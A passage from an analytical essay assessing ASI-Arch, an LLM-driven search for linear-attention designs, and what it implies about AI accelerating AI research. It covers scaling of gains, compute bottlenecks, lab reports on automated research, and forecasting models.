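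| System | Trials | Size at which the gain was measured | Baseline | Equal for both sides | Gain of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 1.3 billion | DeltaNet | training tokens | 0.97 points, 14 tests |
| Genesys | 1,162 | 350 million | best of five human designs | training tokens | 0.03 points, nine tests |
| AIRA-Compose | 11 agents, 24 hours | 1 billion | Llama 3.2 | model size | 3.8% |
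| AIRA-Design | 20 agents | small models | best human results, Long Range Arena | same tests | 2.3% and 2.6% below baseline |
| Team of 16 | 80, of which 63 trained | 1.3 billion | Gated DeltaNet-2 | training computation | 1.88 points, eight tests |

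## What does it show about AI speeding up AI research?

ASI-Arch shows that language models from April 2025 could run a long series of experiments in one narrow field of AI research and find designs that predict text better than DeltaNet. It doesn't show that they made the research faster. The gains of 0.97 and 0.34 points are differences in test scores and don't measure speed, but New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, an article about the successor system ASI-Evolve, took them to mean that the AI was "nearly three times faster at improving itself". The system also didn't improve itself, because the search didn't change o3 and GPT-4.1, the models that did the designing.

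### Who decided what

Xu and colleagues write that ASI-Arch works "without human intervention". This is true of the loop of proposing, training and analysing, but people made most of the decisions around it:

| Part of the work | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | better linear attention, starting from DeltaNet | – |
| Ideas | the choice of about 100 papers, the rules in the prompts | each change to a layer and the reasons for it |
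| Code | the surrounding network, the limits every layer had to respect | the layer itself, repairs |
| Evaluation | the tests, the fitness formula, the baselines' grades | each design's grade, the analysis of its results |
| Scaling up | the designs to retrain, the five finalists, the final tests | – |

The developers later handed another task to AI by having GPT-5.5 gather the literature for a short run. Choosing the research goal is harder to hand over, and that choice mattered a great deal. Linear attention suits this kind of search because a layer is a small piece of code, a test takes a few hours, and improvement can be measured with a number. Many research problems have none of these advantages.

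Weixian Xu, a co-author of both ASI-Arch and ASI-Evolve, told the Chinese technology site 36Kr that with ASI-Evolve "the initial experimental purpose and core ideas are always proposed by humans", according to New Atlas. He compared the system to an efficient collaborator that quickly explores a direction people have set. His description also fits ASI-Arch if "core ideas" means the direction of the search, since language models produced the individual designs.

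### The superintelligence claim

In 2025, Liu and colleagues called ASI-Arch the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research. Superintelligence usually means ability far beyond that of the best human experts. To show it even in this one field, they would have had to compare ASI-Arch with experts given the same problem and the same 20,000 GPU hours, which they did not do. Their evidence was a set of designs that beat two human baselines by small margins, mostly by recombining known parts.

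Xu and colleagues dropped the claim from the title, abstract, introduction and conclusion of the 2026 version. They now write of "AI-driven AI research" and say that AI's ability to complete long, difficult research tasks is largely unexplored. The system's name still includes "ASI", short for artificial superintelligence, and in the introduction they still announce a shift from automated optimization to automated innovation.

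### From a design to faster progress

A more modest claim would be that systems like ASI-Arch speed up AI progress. For that to follow from this result, four things have to be true:

1. The search finds good designs cheaply in small networks.
2. Their gains survive in large networks.
3. The gains are large compared with other sources of progress.
4. Developers adopt the designs.

The evidence that discovery takes little compute is the best of the four. The search took about 190 GPU hours for each of the 105 designs, and a single small test took fewer than six. Xu and colleagues say that human researchers typically need months of expert effort to produce one state-of-the-art architecture. This comparison is too generous to ASI-Arch because it leaves out the time people spent building the system and compares different products. Gated DeltaNet, a human design, ended up in large commercial models,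 while a typical member of the 105 is a variation on another member that beat DeltaNet in a short training run. Nobody has timed people on the same task, so the result does not measure a speed-up.

### Do small gains grow or vanish?

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) distinguishes improvements that save the same share of compute at every size (a better constant) from those that save a larger share as budgets grow (a better exponent).

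Suppose design A cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.2 at every size. Design B starts out worse than the baseline, with a factor of 0.8, but its factor doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. ASI-Arch's first filter would have kept A and rejected B. After five tenfold increases, however, A would still cut compute by a factor of 1.2, while B would cut it by a factor of almost 26. That is about the gap in compute between ASI-Arch's small networks, which take roughly 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to train, and a large model of 2023.

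Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most algorithmic progress in language models came from improvements whose gains depend on scale. They trained small networks with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they estimated that progress since 2012 had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and training text 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The gains from the first two depend on scale, while most of the other changes saved about the same at every size.

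Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the extrapolation heroic because it stretches the results of small experiments over five tenfold increases in compute. But Sanderson and colleagues' *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) also supports the general point. It found that the advances with the largest effects tend to depend on compute, and that they had no effect or did slight harm in the study's own small model. Advances that helped at every size tended not to involve attention. ASI-Arch worked on a substitute for attention, so its small tests may be in the area where such tests are least reliable.

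Small tests can detect some improvements. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than ASI-Arch used per design, an LSTM already needed 26 times as much compute to match a transformer. A filter like ASI-Arch's would have detected the transformer, the most important architecture of the past decade, but probably not the better balance between network size and amount of training text, which makes almost no difference in small networks.

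In ASI-Arch's own tests, the finalists' lead over DeltaNet on benchmarks shrinks as the models get larger, but their lead in predicting text does not. Their average perplexity on Wikipedia text is 2.9% lower than DeltaNet's at 340 million parameters and 4.8% lower at 1.3 billion. The designs may still be useful in larger models, but two sizes and one run per design can't establish that they improve faster with size than DeltaNet does, and the largest models are about a thousand times bigger than the largest tested here.

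### A gain of 1.37, or 1.06

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by estimating how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. At 1.3 billion parameters, the finalists' loss on Wikipedia text is about 0.05 lower than DeltaNet's. By the DeepMind formula, DeltaNet would need 1.37 times as much training text to match them. But the finalists take an average of 1.29 times as long per token as DeltaNet, so DeltaNet would need only 1.06 times as much computing time, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no gain.

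In Gundlach and colleagues' study, most of the changes that did not depend on scale contributed less than 1.5 each. By that standard, 1.37 would be a respectable improvement and 1.06 a minor one.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24 per year. At that rate, a factor of 1.37 would equal about a year and a half of progress in recipes, and 1.06 about three months. The recipes include optimizers and training schedules as well as architecture, so architecture alone contributed a factor of less than 3.7.

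If data matters this much, it may be a better target for automated research. Patel and Han relay Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in data are the kind automated researchers could find simply by testing. ASI-Evolve has already tried data cleaning. However, Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models. They also suspect that model research was valuable mainly because it made larger training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only at scale. Nobody has tested whether ASI-Arch's designs help prevent such failures.

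At the frontier, compute matters more than shared algorithmic improvements or developers' private methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements gave a 7.5-fold gain. It also finds that private methods can differ in efficiency by a factor of up to 61, so a good method may be worth a lot to the company that has it.

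Companies hope to combine many such factors. According to the programmer Simon Willison's partial transcript (2026) of Anthropic's video for investors, co-founder Tom Brown calls them compute multipliers. He says that they stack, and that Claude will be able to discover them entirely by itself. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, however, the combined changes delivered a total gain of 7.9 times, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual gains. ASI-Arch's 105 designs are alternatives for the same layer, so their gains can't simply be multiplied.

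### Adoption

Gated DeltaNet appeared in December 2024, and by February 2026, 14 months later, Alibaba had released Qwen3.5, which uses it. ASI-Arch's designs have been public for more than 14 months, but humans designed the linear layers in Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Yandex's model. Xu and colleagues don't list use in a released model among the contributions of their 2026 paper. A company could be using one of ASI-Arch's designs without having announced it.

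Slow adoption is weak evidence against a design, because developers rarely change a method that works. A large training run is expensive, and an unfamiliar component adds a risk of failure. Researchers proposed hundreds of alternatives to Adam, the standard optimizer, over nearly a decade before one of them, Muon, began to challenge it.

But ASI-Arch's finalists are also slower than DeltaNet and need more memory, and Xu and colleagues leave improving their efficiency to future work. A company that already uses Kimi Delta Attention would have no direct evidence that the finalists beat it.

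### Are experiments the bottleneck?

Even if a language model could have invented and programmed a new layer instantly, ASI-Arch would still have needed its 20,000 GPU hours to train the networks, which would take 13 days on 64 GPUs.

This is the argument that experiments, not ideas, limit the pace of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* invokes a rule from computing, Amdahl's law, to describe such limits. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

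1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and programming and half to training runs. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats compute for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and data. How much it limits progress depends on whether better ideas can make up for missing experiments. That is harder when improvements depend on scale, because researchers can't confirm them in small networks. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

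The main reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. With perfect knowledge of which 105 designs would succeed, ASI-Arch would have needed about 600 GPU hours to train them at the small size and another 2,600 to 7,000 to retrain them, depending on which version of the paper has the right count. That is 16 to 38% of the GPU hours it actually used. A more realistic filter might reject half of the unsuccessful proposals before training and keep all the good ones, which would have saved about 4,700 GPU hours, almost a quarter of the total.

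Avoiding a wrong choice saves more GPU hours when the test is larger. Training one network with 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens takes about as many GPU hours as 66 of ASI-Arch's small tests.

ASI-Arch rejected repeated ideas and faulty code before training, but it didn't predict which designs would perform well. In Genesys, where a language model did rate proposals in advance, the ratings barely correlated with the results.

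Newer models may be better at choosing what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and had Claude models suggest a next step from the same point. Another Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and those of the best model of April 2026 in 64%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models don't yet match researchers' good decisions.

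### What the laboratories report

The strongest evidence on AI doing AI research now comes from the companies that build the models. In an Anthropic experiment that closely resembles ASI-Arch, agents based on Claude worked on the safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

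Unlike ASI-Arch, this experiment compares the agents with humans, though the agents had many more working hours. It shares ASI-Arch's weakness that people chose the problem and the scoring, and its result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

Another Anthropic test measures how much Claude can speed up code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends on how slow the original code was and doesn't carry over to real training runs. But faster experiments ease the compute bottleneck, as better selection does, and ASI-Arch's slow, unoptimized layers would be an obvious place to apply this skill.

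OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change in daily work. In September, the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and researchers were running a record number of experiments each, partly because the company had more compute. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also says that compute limits progress, and that this limit may matter more as other bottlenecks are reduced.

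These activities don't translate directly into faster progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) used this estimate to dispute Anthropic's conclusion that its newest model had not crossed the company's threshold for accelerating research. Anthropic had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5.1, to be well below its human researchers, and the model's effect on the pace of research to be in line with existing trends.

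At these companies, successful work can go straight into the next model, which then helps with the research. ASI-Arch had no such connection, so its designs would have to be built into a model like o3 before they could help the next search.

### What forecasts can take from it

Forecasters want to know whether this loop could sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-unit rise in AI capability, measured on an index by the research group Epoch AI, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the productivity gain per unit has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and they see signs that it is increasing.

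Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes two requirements: AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task, and it has to get more research done per unit of compute. Progress accelerates if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles both. He estimates that each doubling of effort produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52, and progress accelerates in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress contributes more to this result than all his other inputs combined. His model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, so it can't settle the dispute about bottlenecks.

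Attention that needs less compute is an efficiency improvement in Tadepalli's sense, because it would let the same chips run more AI researchers. ASI-Arch's finalists are slower than DeltaNet, so they don't provide this improvement. A forecast that treated the 105 discoveries, or a gain over DeltaNet nearly three times Mamba2's, as a rate of progress would rely on numbers that depend on the choice of baseline and on how many designs the developers retrained.

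ASI-Arch can still inform forecasts. It shows that by July 2025, general-purpose models could write, train and revise working network layers over more than a thousand experiments. It also shows how many GPU hours such a search takes and which decisions people still made, so forecasters can check whether later systems make those decisions themselves.

ASI-Arch could also help measure how a more capable AI affects algorithmic progress when compute for experiments stays the same, which is the measurement Cunningham and colleagues need most. The developers could run the search with several language models of different strengths, give each the same number of GPU hours, and retrain the best designs at a larger size with several random seeds. If much stronger models found only slightly better designs, experiments would be limiting progress in this field more than the quality of ideas. If the designs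 improved greatly, better ideas would be making up for scarce compute.
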